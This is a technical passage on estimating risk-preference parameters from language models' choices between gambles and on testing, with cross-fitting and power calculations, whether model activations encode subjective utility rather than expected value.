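In this parameterization, a larger δ raises the probability weighting curve. An agent with α = 0.6, γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8 values 5%, 50% and 95% chances of $100 at $2.9, $25.9 and $72.4. An agent with α = 0.8, γ = 0.675 and δ = 0.513 values them at $3.3, $25.9 and $74.4. We could in principle distinguish these agents by their choices, but only if some of the sure amounts offered fall within the narrow gaps between their valuations.

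### What the noise adds

Noisy choices contain more information than noiseless ones if the researcher knows how the noise works. Multiplying all payoffs in a pair of single-payoff gambles by ten multiplies both SU values by 10^α. Under the logistic rule, this multiplies the log-odds by the same factor, which is 4.0 if α = 0.6 and 6.3 if α = 0.8. The fit can therefore separate α from δ by how much more consistent the choices become as the stakes rise.

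This evidence is weak when the data are sampled letters. Suppose the (0.6, 0.9) agent has φ = 1.5 and the (0.8, 1.2) agent has φ = 0.56, again with γ = 0.65. Offered a sure $35 or a 50% chance of $100, both take the sure amount 72% of the time. When the payoffs are a tenth as large, the first agent takes the sure amount 56.0% of the time and the second 53.8%. Reducing the standard error to half of that 2.2-point gap would take about 2,000 answers to the question with smaller payoffs.

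Log-odds read from token probabilities could show the difference at once, since they are 0.24 for the first agent and 0.15 for the second. But precise data don't make the logistic rule true. Other rules for turning values into choices are also reasonable, and under three of them the trade-off remains exact:

| What determines the log-odds | Effect of multiplying all payoffs by ten | Separates α from δ? |
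|---|---|---|
| Difference in SU | Multiplies the log-odds by 10^α | Yes |
| Difference in certainty equivalents | Multiplies the log-odds by 10 | No |
| Difference in ln SU | None | No |
| Only which SU is higher | None | No |

In the third rule, the log-odds are φ(ln SU_A − ln SU_B), so multiplying α and δ by c and dividing φ by c leaves every choice probability unchanged. The second rule allows fairer comparisons between utility functions, but on single-payoff gambles it removes the only information that separates α from δ.

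If a language model became more consistent at higher stakes for some unrelated reason, the logistic fit would wrongly give a higher α, and δ would rise with it to preserve the ranking. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, show that similar mistakes can arise more generally. If an agent's parameters vary randomly from choice to choice and its responses are also noisy, it can appear systematically risk-averse or risk-seeking even when its underlying preferences follow EV. It can also appear to have probability weighting when it has none.

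Gambles with two non-zero payoffs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the noise. If a gamble pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, its value is

SU = w(p)·x^α + (1 − w(p))·y^α.

This is a sum, so multiplying α and δ by c no longer raises it to a power, and the ranking can change. With γ = 0.65, the (0.6, 0.9) agent values an even chance of $100 or $50 at $72.9, and the (0.8, 1.2) agent values it at $68.6. Given a choice between this gamble and a sure $70, the first agent prefers the gamble and the second prefers the $70, however noisy their choices are. The (0.8, 0.8) agent with γ = 1 values the gamble at $77.9, above its EV of $75. A choice between the gamble and a sure $76 would therefore distinguish this agent from one that follows EV, which no single-payoff gamble could do.

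### The trade-off between α and φ

The other important trade-off, between α and φ, affects even the simplest model, which has a power utility, no probability weighting and a logistic rule. A higher α makes most differences in SU larger, and a lower φ can cancel the increase. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne trace the problem to the structure of such models in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (2020). They find high correlations between the parameters of the value function and those of the choice rule in prospect theory, in a model of categorization and in a model of memory. Their simulations show that these correlations make it harder to detect associations between a parameter and an outside variable.

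Olschewski and colleagues give an example from a published set of gambles. In one pair, gamble A pays 18 with a probability of 37% and 41 otherwise, while gamble B pays 8 with a probability of 2% and 56 otherwise. In another, C pays 27 with a probability of 76% and 47 otherwise, while D pays 29 with a probability of 12% and 45 otherwise. To the nearest percentage point, an agent with α = 0.8 and φ = 0.12 and an agent with α = 1.2 and φ = 0.0188 both choose B over A 74% of the time and D over C 63% of the time. The first agent is risk-averse and the second risk-seeking, but both prefer B and D because those gambles have much higher expected values than their alternatives.

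Values of φ are also hard to compare between agents. For an even chance of 80 or 20, the certainty equivalent is about 48 if α = 0.8 and about 52 if α = 1.2. If φ = 1 and each agent is offered a sure amount two units below its own certainty equivalent, the agent with α = 0.8 takes the gamble 68% of the time and the agent with α = 1.2 takes it 99% of the time. The second agent would need a φ of about 0.15 to match the first. A researcher who ranked language models by φ alone could mistake a difference in curvature for a difference in consistency.

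### How the gambles change the trade-offs

A recovery study covers only one set of gambles and one grid of agents. Broomell, Sloman and He (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies*, ask how far its results generalize to other gambles and agents. They attribute dependence between parameter estimates to four sources: real variation among participants, the stimuli, the structure of the model and, in Bayesian fits, the prior. Their method isolates the effects of the stimuli and the model.

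The choice of stimuli can make parameter estimates correlated even in ordinary linear regression. If y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise and the two predictors are correlated, the estimates of b₁ and b₂ are also correlated. This correlation does not depend on the true coefficients, and a design with uncorrelated predictors removes it.

Model-driven dependence is harder to remove. In the model y = b₁x₁ + b₁b₂x₂ + noise, both parameters act on x₂. Even when the predictors are uncorrelated, the estimate of b₂ depends on how well the data determine b₁. If x₁ never varies, the data determine only the product b₁b₂. The strength of the dependence also changes with the true parameters. A model of risky choice has a similar structure, because φ multiplies values that α has already transformed.

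Estimates from such a model can also be biased, unlike those in the two linear examples. Broomell and colleagues simulated an agent with a power utility function, a true α of 0.3 and no probability weighting. With φ = 1, the estimates of α averaged 0.30. With φ = 0.2, which makes choices noisier, they averaged 0.59, so the agent looked much less risk-averse even though its utility function was the same. Two language models could therefore differ in fitted curvature only because one answers less consistently.

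Simulating and refitting at every combination of parameters and designs is slow, so they propose a faster approximation. Let P_i be the probability of taking the first option in question i under the true parameters, and Q_i the probability under some other parameters. With n_i answers to each question, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

D = Σ_i n_i [P_i ln(P_i/Q_i) + (1 − P_i) ln((1 − P_i)/(1 − Q_i))].

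D is zero when the two sets of parameters predict the same choices, and it grows as their predictions diverge. Under the method, the chance of estimating the other parameters is roughly proportional to exp(−D), with two correction terms. For the earlier choice between $3.50 and a 50% chance of $10, the two sets predict probabilities of 56.0% and 53.8%, so D is about 0.001 per answer. After 1,000 answers to that question and any number to the larger one, D is about 1 and exp(−D) is about 0.37, so the fit is still quite likely to return the wrong parameters.

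The usual approximation, based on Fisher information, uses only the curvature of D at the true parameters. It implies the estimates form an ellipse around the truth, but when parameters trade off in a non-linear model, the estimates often lie along a bent ridge. Computing D over the whole range of parameters can reveal the bend. Like ordinary recovery, this method assumes the choice model is correct.

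They then applied it to prospect theory, using Glöckner and Pachur's data on 138 choices from each of 66 people. The model's parameters are α, loss aversion λ, φ and the γ of Prelec's one-parameter weighting function. It has no δ, so this analysis doesn't test the trade-off between α and δ. The median estimates were α = 0.71, γ = 0.72, λ = 1.35 and φ = 0.08, and the estimates for every pair of parameters were statistically associated.

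The researchers tested whether the choices required probability weighting and loss aversion, or whether expected utility, with γ = λ = 1, could produce the same estimates. To be cautious, they searched for the values of α and φ that made expected utility hardest to reject, which were 0.75 and 0.06. The joint p-value for γ and λ was 0.0129, so they rejected expected utility. But the power to detect these departures in a single person was only 0.55, or 0.46 when all four parameters of the null hypothesis were fixed. An experiment of this size would miss the median person's probability weighting and loss aversion about half of the time.

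They also created new experiments of the same size by sampling the original gambles with replacement. The power ranged from 0.29 to 0.61, even though the simulated person and the number of choices stayed the same. The stimuli had an even larger effect in their analysis of a categorization model, where the correlation between the model's two parameters was positive in one condition of an experiment and negative in another.

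A language model can answer many more than 138 questions, which should raise the power. The dependence on the gambles matters more here, because a recovery study for one set of gambles only weakly supports a fit to another. The hypothesis they tested also differs from the one that matters for activations. Rejecting expected utility shows that γ or λ departs from 1, but comparing SU with EV also involves α, and an agent can differ greatly from EV while still maximizing expected utility.

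### Remedies and their limits

Choosing better gambles is the most promising remedy. Olschewski and colleagues found that estimates were more accurate when the option with the higher utility in each pair changed somewhere within the plausible range of α. For example, given a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 80 or 20, an agent with α = 0.8 prefers the sure amount and an agent with α = 1.2 prefers the gamble, for any φ. Their gambles gave better estimates than random ones and than the sets researchers commonly use. Intuition is a poor substitute for calculating which gambles are informative, since, as they note, Broomell and Bhatia found in 2014 that sets chosen informally did no better than random sets for prospect theory.

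To separate α from δ, some pairs should include gambles with two non-zero payoffs, and the predicted preference within those pairs should reverse as α and δ rise together. The activation data can still come from single-payoff gambles, but the analysis then assumes that the language model applies the same utility and weighting curves to both kinds. Choosing informative pairs is hard without rough estimates of the parameters, so a small pilot is useful.

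Hierarchical fitting estimates many agents together and pulls each agent's parameters towards the group. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, used a recovery study to show its advantages over separate fits. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* also reports more reliable estimates for individuals. According to Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, the method is particularly helpful when the design is informative but there are too few choices per person. Studies of language models often have plenty of choices but an uninformative design.

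Spektor and Kellen tested a related idea, using estimates from an earlier data set as a prior. This didn't reliably improve recovery, even in a Bayesian version that included the correlations between parameters, but small changes to the experimental design clearly did. In the α–δ case, if the choices fix only the ratio, the prior alone determines which pair with that ratio is estimated. A group prior also moves each agent's SU towards the group's, which is undesirable when the analysis is meant to find that agent's own values.

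Fixing a parameter is simpler, but it can bias the estimates of the others. As Spektor and Kellen recount, Nilsson and colleagues found that loss aversion and the exponent for losses were extremely hard to recover because each could compensate for the other, so they set the exponent for losses equal to the one for gains. For gambles with only gains, the corresponding step is to set δ = 1, but on noiseless single-payoff choices the estimate of α then becomes α/δ. Agents with (α, δ) of (0.6, 0.9) and (0.8, 1.2) both get an estimated α of 0.67, and the (0.8, 0.8) agent with γ = 1 gets an estimated α of 1. These estimates look stable and predict every choice correctly, so neither a narrow interval nor good held-out accuracy would reveal the mistake.

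Researchers can also change the choice rule. Olschewski and colleagues found that rescaling utilities to a standard range reduced the correlation between α and φ and improved the estimates of φ, but could worsen those of α. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues suggest letting the parameters vary from choice to choice, or using a constant error rate. But with a constant error rate, only the ranking of the gambles affects the choices, so the trade-off between α and δ becomes exact again.

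When only single-payoff gambles are available, the certainty equivalent may be a better regressor than SU. The certainty equivalent depends only on δ/α and γ, which the choices can determine. For the (0.8, 0.8) agent with γ = 1, it equals EV exactly, so it creates no spurious remainder. However, using it requires an additional assumption, because the regression then tests whether activations rise in proportion to dollars of value, and the agent's utility might be a curved function of those dollars.

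## Fitting and testing on the same trials

If the same trials supply both the choices and the activations, the fitted regressor can match the activations even if they don't represent the agent's valuation. Researchers use the word circularity for this, which covers three separate problems. The fit can absorb noise that also affects the activations (overfitting). The researcher can pick a layer or a formula because it scored well and then report that same score (selection). At the point where a language model gives its answer, the activations determine the choice probabilities, so a regressor that predicts the choices must also match part of the activations (the readout problem). Splitting the data deals with overfitting and selection but not with the readout problem.

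The usual definition of circular analysis comes from *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), in which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. The typical cause is "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and to analyse what was selected. This is an error whenever the result would depend on the selection even without a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They didn't conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because the distortion can be small.

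### Noise that the fit absorbs

Suppose a researcher measures a language model's log-odds on n different questions. Each measurement equals the choice model's prediction plus a deviation e, with standard deviation σ. In an animal, e might come from a lapse of attention that also changes its neurons' firing. In a language model, e comes mostly from the question. For example, the language model may favor round amounts, which would affect both its log-odds and the activations that produce them. Randomly sampling answer letters also adds noise, but this noise doesn't affect the activations at the answer position, because the network computes them before the letter is drawn.

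An activation can therefore have some correlation ρ with e even if it doesn't carry SU. A least-squares fit with k free parameters moves the predictions slightly towards the observed deviations, and on average this shift contains a share k/n of the variance of e. (This is exact for a linear model and roughly right for a smooth one.) The worst case is an agent that follows EV, because its estimated EV-orthogonal remainder consists only of absorbed noise. That remainder has a standard deviation of σ√(k/n), and its covariance with the standardized activation is ρσk/n. Their correlation is therefore about

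ρσ(k/n) / (σ√(k/n)) = ρ√(k/n).

Here k leaves out φ and b, which for this agent only rescale the EV difference or add a constant. With 1,000 questions and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| What the researcher fits | k | Share of noise absorbed | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, γ and δ | 3 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| A free utility for each of 100 gambles | about 100 | 10% | 0.16 |
| A free utility for each of 500 gambles | about 500 | 50% | 0.35 |

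With three parameters, the spurious correlation is tiny and shrinks as the number of questions grows. But the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so in this worst case a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 11% of the time, however many questions there were. If the agent really departs from EV, part of the remainder is real and the bias is smaller.

The problem is much worse when every item has its own free utility. A spurious correlation of 0.35 is about 11 standard errors from zero, so the test would almost always find an effect. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate utility to each task and, partly for this reason, tested its probe on an independent run with different tasks.

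Economists call this effect own-observation bias. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) simulated a two-stage regression with 200 first-stage coefficients, 1,000 observations and a true effect of zero. When both stages used the same data, the estimates averaged 0.32, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. The average fell to −0.03 when each stage used different data, and 94% of the intervals contained zero.

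### Choosing the site that scores best

With 42 layers and five token positions, a researcher can train 210 probes on a language model and report the one that predicts SU best on the test gambles. Even if none of these sites carried any information about SU, the correlation between a probe's predictions and SU would vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.10 over 100 test gambles. If the sites were independent, the best of the 210 correlations would be 0.28 on average. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of sites is smaller, but even 20 independent sites would give 0.19. With 1,000 test gambles, these averages would fall to 0.09 for 210 sites and 0.06 for 20.

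Training and testing each probe on different gambles doesn't prevent this if the researcher chooses the site by its test score. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the distortion can be, using brain images from people who judged pictures of objects. They first used all the data to select the voxels (small volumes of brain) that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier seemed to identify both the type of object and the person's task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without the test data, accuracy fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the task.

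A researcher who tries ten utility functions and keeps the one that best matches the activations has partly fitted the regressor to the activations, so it no longer represents only what the choices imply. The researcher should instead choose the functional form by how well it predicts held-out choices, before looking at any activations.

One shortcut is to pick the layer where EV scores best, then test the EV-orthogonal remainder there on the same gambles. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that the estimates for orthogonal contrasts can still be dependent if the design is unbalanced or the noise is correlated. In an ordinary regression, the shortcut works if the remainder is uncorrelated with EV over exactly the gambles analysed, and if the noise is independent and equally large for each gamble. Repeated gambles would violate the noise condition. The layer that best represents EV may also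 be the wrong place to look for SU.

### A study without a split

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied how Gemma-2-9B-it processes descriptions of pain and pleasure. Each prompt asked the model to choose 1, 2 or 3 and maximise its points, which equalled the number it chose. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also bring pain, and in others, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The intensity was either a number from 1 to 10 or one of eight verbal grades. Bianco and Shiller trained probes on the first 16 of the model's 42 layers to distinguish pain from pleasure and to predict the intensity.

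They fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts. They say so openly and don't claim that the probes would work on new ones. The probe for pain versus pleasure separated the two perfectly from the earliest layers, with an AUC of 1.00. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random pleasure prompt above a random pain prompt.) But only 36 different prompts mention pain or pleasure, while each residual-stream activation in this model has 3,584 numbers. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that a flat boundary can separate up to n points in n − 1 dimensions however they are labelled, unless the points line up in a special way. The probe could therefore have scored perfectly even if the activations contained no information about pain or pleasure.

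In this case the probe might well have passed a proper test, since the words "pain" and "pleasure" are in the prompts. Bianco and Shiller compared it with a regression on word counts, whose AUC was 0.259, or 0.741 with its direction reversed. This baseline is puzzling because the counts include those two words, which should separate the prompts perfectly, and a regression scored on its own training data should not fall below 0.5. So the difference between the probe's 1.00 and the baseline's 0.741 is poor evidence that the activations contain more than the wording.

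The search over sites also used the same prompts. In the residual stream, the best R² for the intensity of pleasure was 0.641 at the final token and 0.813 when the search covered the last five tokens. Some of this increase may be real, but adding sites to a search can never lower the maximum. The paper's steering experiments, which add a direction to the activations and measure how the answer changes, don't rely on the probes' accuracy.

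### When the activations already determine the answer

A language model converts its last state into token probabilities in two steps, which *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) sets out in a formula. It first normalises the residual stream at the final position, which gives a list of numbers z. It then multiplies z by the unembedding matrix, which holds a list of weights w for each token. The result for a token is its logit, w·z. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. This sum is the same for A and B, so it cancels from their ratio:

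ln P("A") − ln P("B") = w_A·z − w_B·z = (w_A − w_B)·z.

The log-odds are therefore a linear function of the final normalised state. (Some language models, including Gemma 2, compress the logits before this last step, so for them the relation is only approximately linear.)

Now suppose the fitted SU difference correlates r with the log-odds. A regression with a single predictor has an R² equal to the squared correlation, so

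R² = r²

when (w_A − w_B)·z predicts the SU difference. If r = 0.9, R² is 0.81. No one has trained a probe yet, because the weights come from the language model itself and the regression adds only a slope and an intercept. A least-squares probe trained on all of z could use the same weights, so on its training data its R² must be at least 0.81.

Holding out gambles doesn't help, because if the fitted curves predict the log-odds equally well for new gambles, the unembedding difference also predicts SU equally well for them. The better the curves predict the log-odds, the higher this guaranteed score.

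Controlling for EV doesn't help either. Suppose the SU difference correlates 0.9 with the log-odds, the EV difference correlates 0.85 with them, and the two differences correlate 0.95 with each other. The correlation between the log-odds and the EV-orthogonal remainder is then

(0.9 − 0.85 × 0.95) / √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.30.

Across 1,000 questions this would be highly significant, but it would only repeat the finding that SU predicts the choices better than EV does. Researchers who probe for SU at the answer position should therefore report r² as the baseline. They can also remove the component of z along w_A − w_B and test whether the rest still predicts SU.

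A score of r² is not evidence against a representation of value, because a network that computed both SU values and chose by comparing them would get the same score.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to earlier layers, because later layers can change the state before the language model applies the unembedding matrix. Researchers sometimes apply this matrix to earlier layers anyway, a method known as the logit lens. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at an earlier one, and that information the network uses later may not show up as a top-ranked token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) finds that the logit lens gives a biased estimate of the final output. An earlier layer's R² could therefore be far below r², so a high R² there is a real finding.

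The finding may still be about the answer rather than value. The tuned-lens paper reports that in GPT-2 the logit-lens predictions approached the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. As a check on their steering method, Bianco and Shiller added the direction w_2 − w_3 to the activations after 16 of the 42 layers. At the largest doses, this raised the log-odds of 2 over 3 by 50 or lowered them by 59. The direction that separated pleasure from pain changed them by at most 1.6 at the same site. The answer direction can therefore strongly affect the choice long before the final layer, at least when a researcher adds it.

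The derivation doesn't apply to prompts that show a single gamble, because they have no options A and B. It becomes relevant again if the prompt asks for a price or a rating, since the final state then determines the probabilities of the possible numbers. It also applies to single gambles if every question offers the same alternative, such as a sure $40, because the SU difference is then the gamble's own SU minus a constant, and the log-odds predict that SU directly.

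### Splitting by gamble

Random splits of trials are unsafe because trials with the same gamble aren't independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the general mistake of treating related observations as independent, and reports finding it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. The problem is especially severe for a language model because identical prompts produce identical activations, apart from rounding, so a random split can put copies of the same activations in both the training and test data.

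*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects a similar error in its earlier version. Its probes use a language model's activations to predict which of two replies a person preferred. In the first version, the probes were tested on examples derived from their own training pairs, and a linear probe reached 84.5%. It reached only 61.5% in the corrected analysis, which keeps each pair entirely in either the training set or the test set. Leakage can also lower a probe's score. Another probe, which judged each reply separately, rose from 21.75% to 54.9% after the correction. It may have scored below chance at first because it matched a test reply to its near-identical partner from training, which had the opposite label.

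If each gamble appears in several pairs, every question that contains a test gamble has to stay out of the fit, so keeping pairs together isn't enough. If a researcher holds out a fifth of the gambles and the pairs are random, only 64% of the pairs contain no test gamble. Another 4% contain only test gambles, and the remaining 32% mix the two and can't be used for fitting or testing. Pairing training gambles only with each other, and test gambles likewise, avoids this loss, but the researcher has to plan it before collecting the choices.

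### Cross-fitting

With a single split, only the held-out gambles contribute to the result. Cross-fitting exchanges the roles of the two parts, so that every gamble contributes. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) uses the term for exactly this exchange, followed by averaging. With five groups of gambles, the procedure is:

1. Fit α, γ, δ and φ to the choices among the gambles in four groups.
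2. Use the same four groups to choose the layer and token and to train any probe.
3. Compute SU for the gambles in the fifth group and compare it with their activations.
4. Repeat this with each group left out in turn, and average the five results.

The researcher has to redo step 2 from scratch each time. If they choose the layer only once, using all the gambles, the selection problem remains even though every probe has its own test data.

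Splitting the data makes the first stage less precise. With random pairs, each fit uses 64% of the choices, which makes the standard errors of the parameters about 25% larger. In the simulation by Ahrens and colleagues, splitting removed the bias but increased the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.04 to 0.17. The result also depends on how the gambles happen to fall into groups, so the procedure is worth repeating with several random divisions. Cross-fitting makes the errors in α and γ independent of the noise in the test activations, but it doesn't remove those errors.

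The scale of SU also depends on the fitted α. If one fit gives α = 0.80 and another gives α = 0.88, a sure $100 has a utility of 39.8 in the first and 57.5 in the second. Pooling the raw SU values would create differences between groups that don't come from the gambles. The researcher can avoid this by running a separate regression in each group and standardizing SU within it, or by converting SU to certainty equivalents.

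### Separate prompts for choosing and viewing

To avoid the readout problem, the researcher can fit the curves to two-option questions and record the activations from prompts that only describe one gamble, so that the final state isn't used to produce an A-or-B answer. Some studies of monkeys similarly use separate trials for choosing and viewing. The viewing prompt shouldn't ask for a price or rating, for the reason given above. The researcher still needs to split by gamble, because a peculiarity of the gamble, such as an unusually round payoff, can affect both the choices and the recorded activations.

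The drawback, as described earlier, is that the language model may value the gamble differently in the two prompts. The mismatch could be extreme here, because a viewing prompt gives the model no reason to value the gamble at all. Even when utilities fit choices well, they may not apply elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, yet the paper reports a gap between them and the models' behavior.

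### Reading before the options can be compared

The last remedy is to keep the choice prompt but record the activations earlier, at the end of the first gamble's description. In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so these activations can't contain a comparison with the second gamble. The instructions can already mention the upcoming choice, which makes the context more similar to that of the fitted choices than a viewing prompt would be.

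Moving back only a token or two would not be enough. In Bianco and Shiller's study, the direction separating pleasure from pain had its strongest correlation with the answer logits, about 0.985, at the second-to-last token. By then the prompt had already described all the options and their consequences.

Reading the activations early, at the end of the first gamble's description, has drawbacks. It measures only the first gamble, so each gamble has to appear first in some trials. Changing the second gamble doesn't change these activations, so the sample size is the number of different first gambles, even if the researcher asks 50 questions about each. The second option also has to be unpredictable, because if the prompt has already given the alternative as $40, the model can compare the two immediately. Finally, the model may not have computed a value for the first gamble by the end of its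 description. Later tokens can draw on that description again, so the model could instead compare payoffs and probabilities directly once both gambles are present. A negative result from the early reading would not rule this out.

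## When the fitted regressor is nearly the same as expected value

Even when the choices and activations come from different gambles, SU may be so close to EV that a regression would need a very large number of gambles to separate them. The researcher can estimate that number before recording anything.

### The size of the overlap

Take single-payoff gambles in which the probability p and the payoff x are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for the largest payoff. For an agent with w(p) = p, EV is px and SU is px^α. Over this range the average of x^k is 1/(k + 1), and the same holds for p, so:

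Cov(EV, SU) = 1/(3(α + 2)) − 1/(8(α + 1))

Var(EV) = 1/9 − 1/16

Var(SU) = 1/(3(2α + 1)) − 1/(4(α + 1)²).

At α = 0.88, the median that Tversky and Kahneman found, these come to 0.04925, 0.04861 and 0.05004. The correlation is therefore

r = 0.04925 / √(0.04861 × 0.05004) ≈ 0.9986.

A probe that recovered EV perfectly would predict SU with an R² of 0.997. In an encoding model with both regressors, their correlation multiplies the variance of SU's coefficient by 1/(1 − r²), or about 360 (the variance inflation factor), and its standard error by 19.

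To turn this into a number of gambles, suppose that an activation depends linearly on SU, that SU explains 20% of its variance, and that the rest is independent noise. EV alone would explain 0.2r², so adding SU explains a further 0.2(1 − r²). Dividing by the unexplained 80% gives the effect size f² = (1 − r²)/4. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / f² ≈ 31.4 / (1 − r²).

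| Agent | Correlation of SU and EV | Variance inflation | Gambles needed, controlling for EV | Gambles needed, controlling for EV, p and x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.88, w(p) = p | 0.9986 | 360 | 11,300 | 34,000 |
| α = 0.7, w(p) = p | 0.989 | 47 | 1,500 | 5,700 |
| α = 0.5, w(p) = p | 0.962 | 13.5 | 420 | 2,400 |
| α = 0.88, γ = 0.65 | 0.994 | 82 | 2,600 | 4,100 |

The last column matters because a unit may respond to payoff and probability separately. At α = 0.88 with w(p) = p, those two responses can reproduce about two-thirds of the part of SU that is orthogonal to EV, so controlling for them triples the number of gambles needed. Probability weighting makes SU easier to separate from EV, although it and utility curvature partly offset each other here. With γ = 0.65 and no utility curvature, 2,100 gambles would be enough when controlling for EV.

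These figures are for a single activation chosen in advance. A Bonferroni correction for testing all 3,584 numbers in Gemma-2-9B's residual stream would raise the 11,300 to about 39,000.

A language model can process that many prompts with little compute. But a test this sensitive also detects small errors in the regression, such as assuming that activations are linear in EV. Suppose a unit encodes EV^0.88, a slightly compressed version of EV that has nothing to do with the agent's attitude to risk. The part of EV^0.88 that is orthogonal to EV correlates 0.50 with the corresponding part of SU at α = 0.88. If EV^0.88 explains 20% of the unit's variance, the test would wrongly find SU more often as the number of gambles grows, 29% of the time with 11,300 gambles and 75% with 40,000. Adding a curved term such as EV² or EV·ln(EV) to the regression removes most of this problem but further reduces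 power.

### Splitting the regressor into two predictions

A single coefficient on SU provides little protection against such mistakes, because any response that correlates with the remainder can make it positive. The two fitted curves predict more than that. The earlier approximation of SU for single-payoff gambles had one correction to EV, (α − 1)·px ln x, for utility curvature. Prelec's one-parameter weighting adds a second, because at α = γ = 1 the rate of change of SU with γ is xp ln p ln(−ln p). For an agent close to EV, then,

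SU ≈ EV + (α − 1)·px ln x + (γ − 1)·xp ln p ln(−ln p).

Payoffs should be measured in units close to the largest payoff, so that ln x stays small. For an agent with α = 0.88 and γ = 0.65, and payoffs in units of $100, the approximation gives 0.456 for a 50% chance of $100, and the exact value is 0.455. It is less accurate for a 5% chance of $100, giving 0.108 instead of 0.130. With payoffs in dollars, it would give 17.9 for the 50% gamble instead of 26.2.

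The researcher can now regress activations on EV and the other two terms, leaving all three coefficients free. If a unit responds to SU with a slope of b, the coefficients should be b, b(α − 1) and b(γ − 1). With the values of α and γ fitted to this agent's choices, they are b, −0.12b and −0.35b. The curvature and weighting coefficients should therefore both have the opposite sign to EV's coefficient, and the weighting coefficient should be 2.9 times the curvature coefficient. That ratio doesn't depend on the payoffs' unit of measurement.

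A fourth term helps to rule out compressed EV. The rate of change of SU with δ, the second Prelec parameter, is px ln p. EV^0.88 is what SU becomes when α and δ are both 0.88 and γ is 1, the case in which choices between single-payoff gambles follow EV exactly. The candidates then differ as follows, with each coefficient given as a multiple of EV's:

| What the unit carries | px ln x | xp ln p ln(−ln p) | px ln p |
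|---|---|---|---|
| SU with α = 0.88, γ = 0.65, δ = 1 | −0.12 | −0.35 | 0 |
| SU with α = 0.88, w(p) = p | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| EV^0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| EV | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new terms make the estimates less precise, because they correlate with EV and with one another, and the researcher has to estimate several coefficients instead of one. Wide intervals would be compatible with every row of the table. The predicted ratio is also uncertain, because α and γ are estimates. In a convincing result, the intervals would contain the predicted ratio and exclude the rows for EV and EV^0.88.

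For agents further from EV, the researcher can replace the two approximate terms with the exact differences px^α − px and w(p)x − px. On the scale used here, a unit that carries SU should have roughly the same slope on both differences as on EV.

### Using the difference as a regressor

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) dealt with a similar overlap in a study of learning, *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. They scanned 17 people who each made about 200 two-stage choices. Each first choice led to one second-stage state 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. A "model-free" learner repeats a first choice that ended in a reward. A "model-based" learner also considers whether the transition was common or rare, so a reward after a rare transition makes it more likely to switch its first choice. The two learners' reward prediction errors therefore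 differ, but they still correlate.

Daw and colleagues regressed the brain signal on the model-free prediction error and on the difference between the model-based and model-free errors. They used the difference instead of the model-based error because it was less correlated with the model-free error and let them directly test the null hypothesis that the signal was purely model-free. They also orthogonalized the difference with respect to the model-free error. The difference had a significant effect in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain, a region that researchers had associated with model-free learning.

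The equivalent for gambles is

activation = b₀ + b₁·EV + b₂·(SU − EV) + noise.

At α = 0.88 with w(p) = p, the difference SU − EV has a correlation of only 0.24 with EV, compared with 0.9986 for SU itself. This looks like a great improvement, but rearranging the terms gives

b₁·EV + b₂·(SU − EV) = (b₁ − b₂)·EV + b₂·SU.

So b₂ and its standard error are exactly those that SU would have had in a regression with EV, and the test still needs 11,300 gambles. The correlation is lower, but the difference barely varies, with a standard deviation of 0.012 compared with 0.22 for SU.

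Using the difference between SU and EV as a regressor makes the results easier to interpret. If SU and EV are on the same scale, the coefficient on the difference, b₂, is zero for a unit that carries EV and equal to the coefficient on EV, b₁, for a unit that carries SU, so b₂/b₁ shows where a unit lies between them. The researcher can then compare this neural estimate with behavior, as Daw and colleagues did across people. In the right ventral striatum, they found that the difference regressor had a larger effect in people whose choices depended more on model-based values (r² = 0.28, p = 0.027). A mistake in the form of the regression would be a less likely explanation for a result like this, because the mistake would have to vary with people's choices.

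### What statistical adjustments can do

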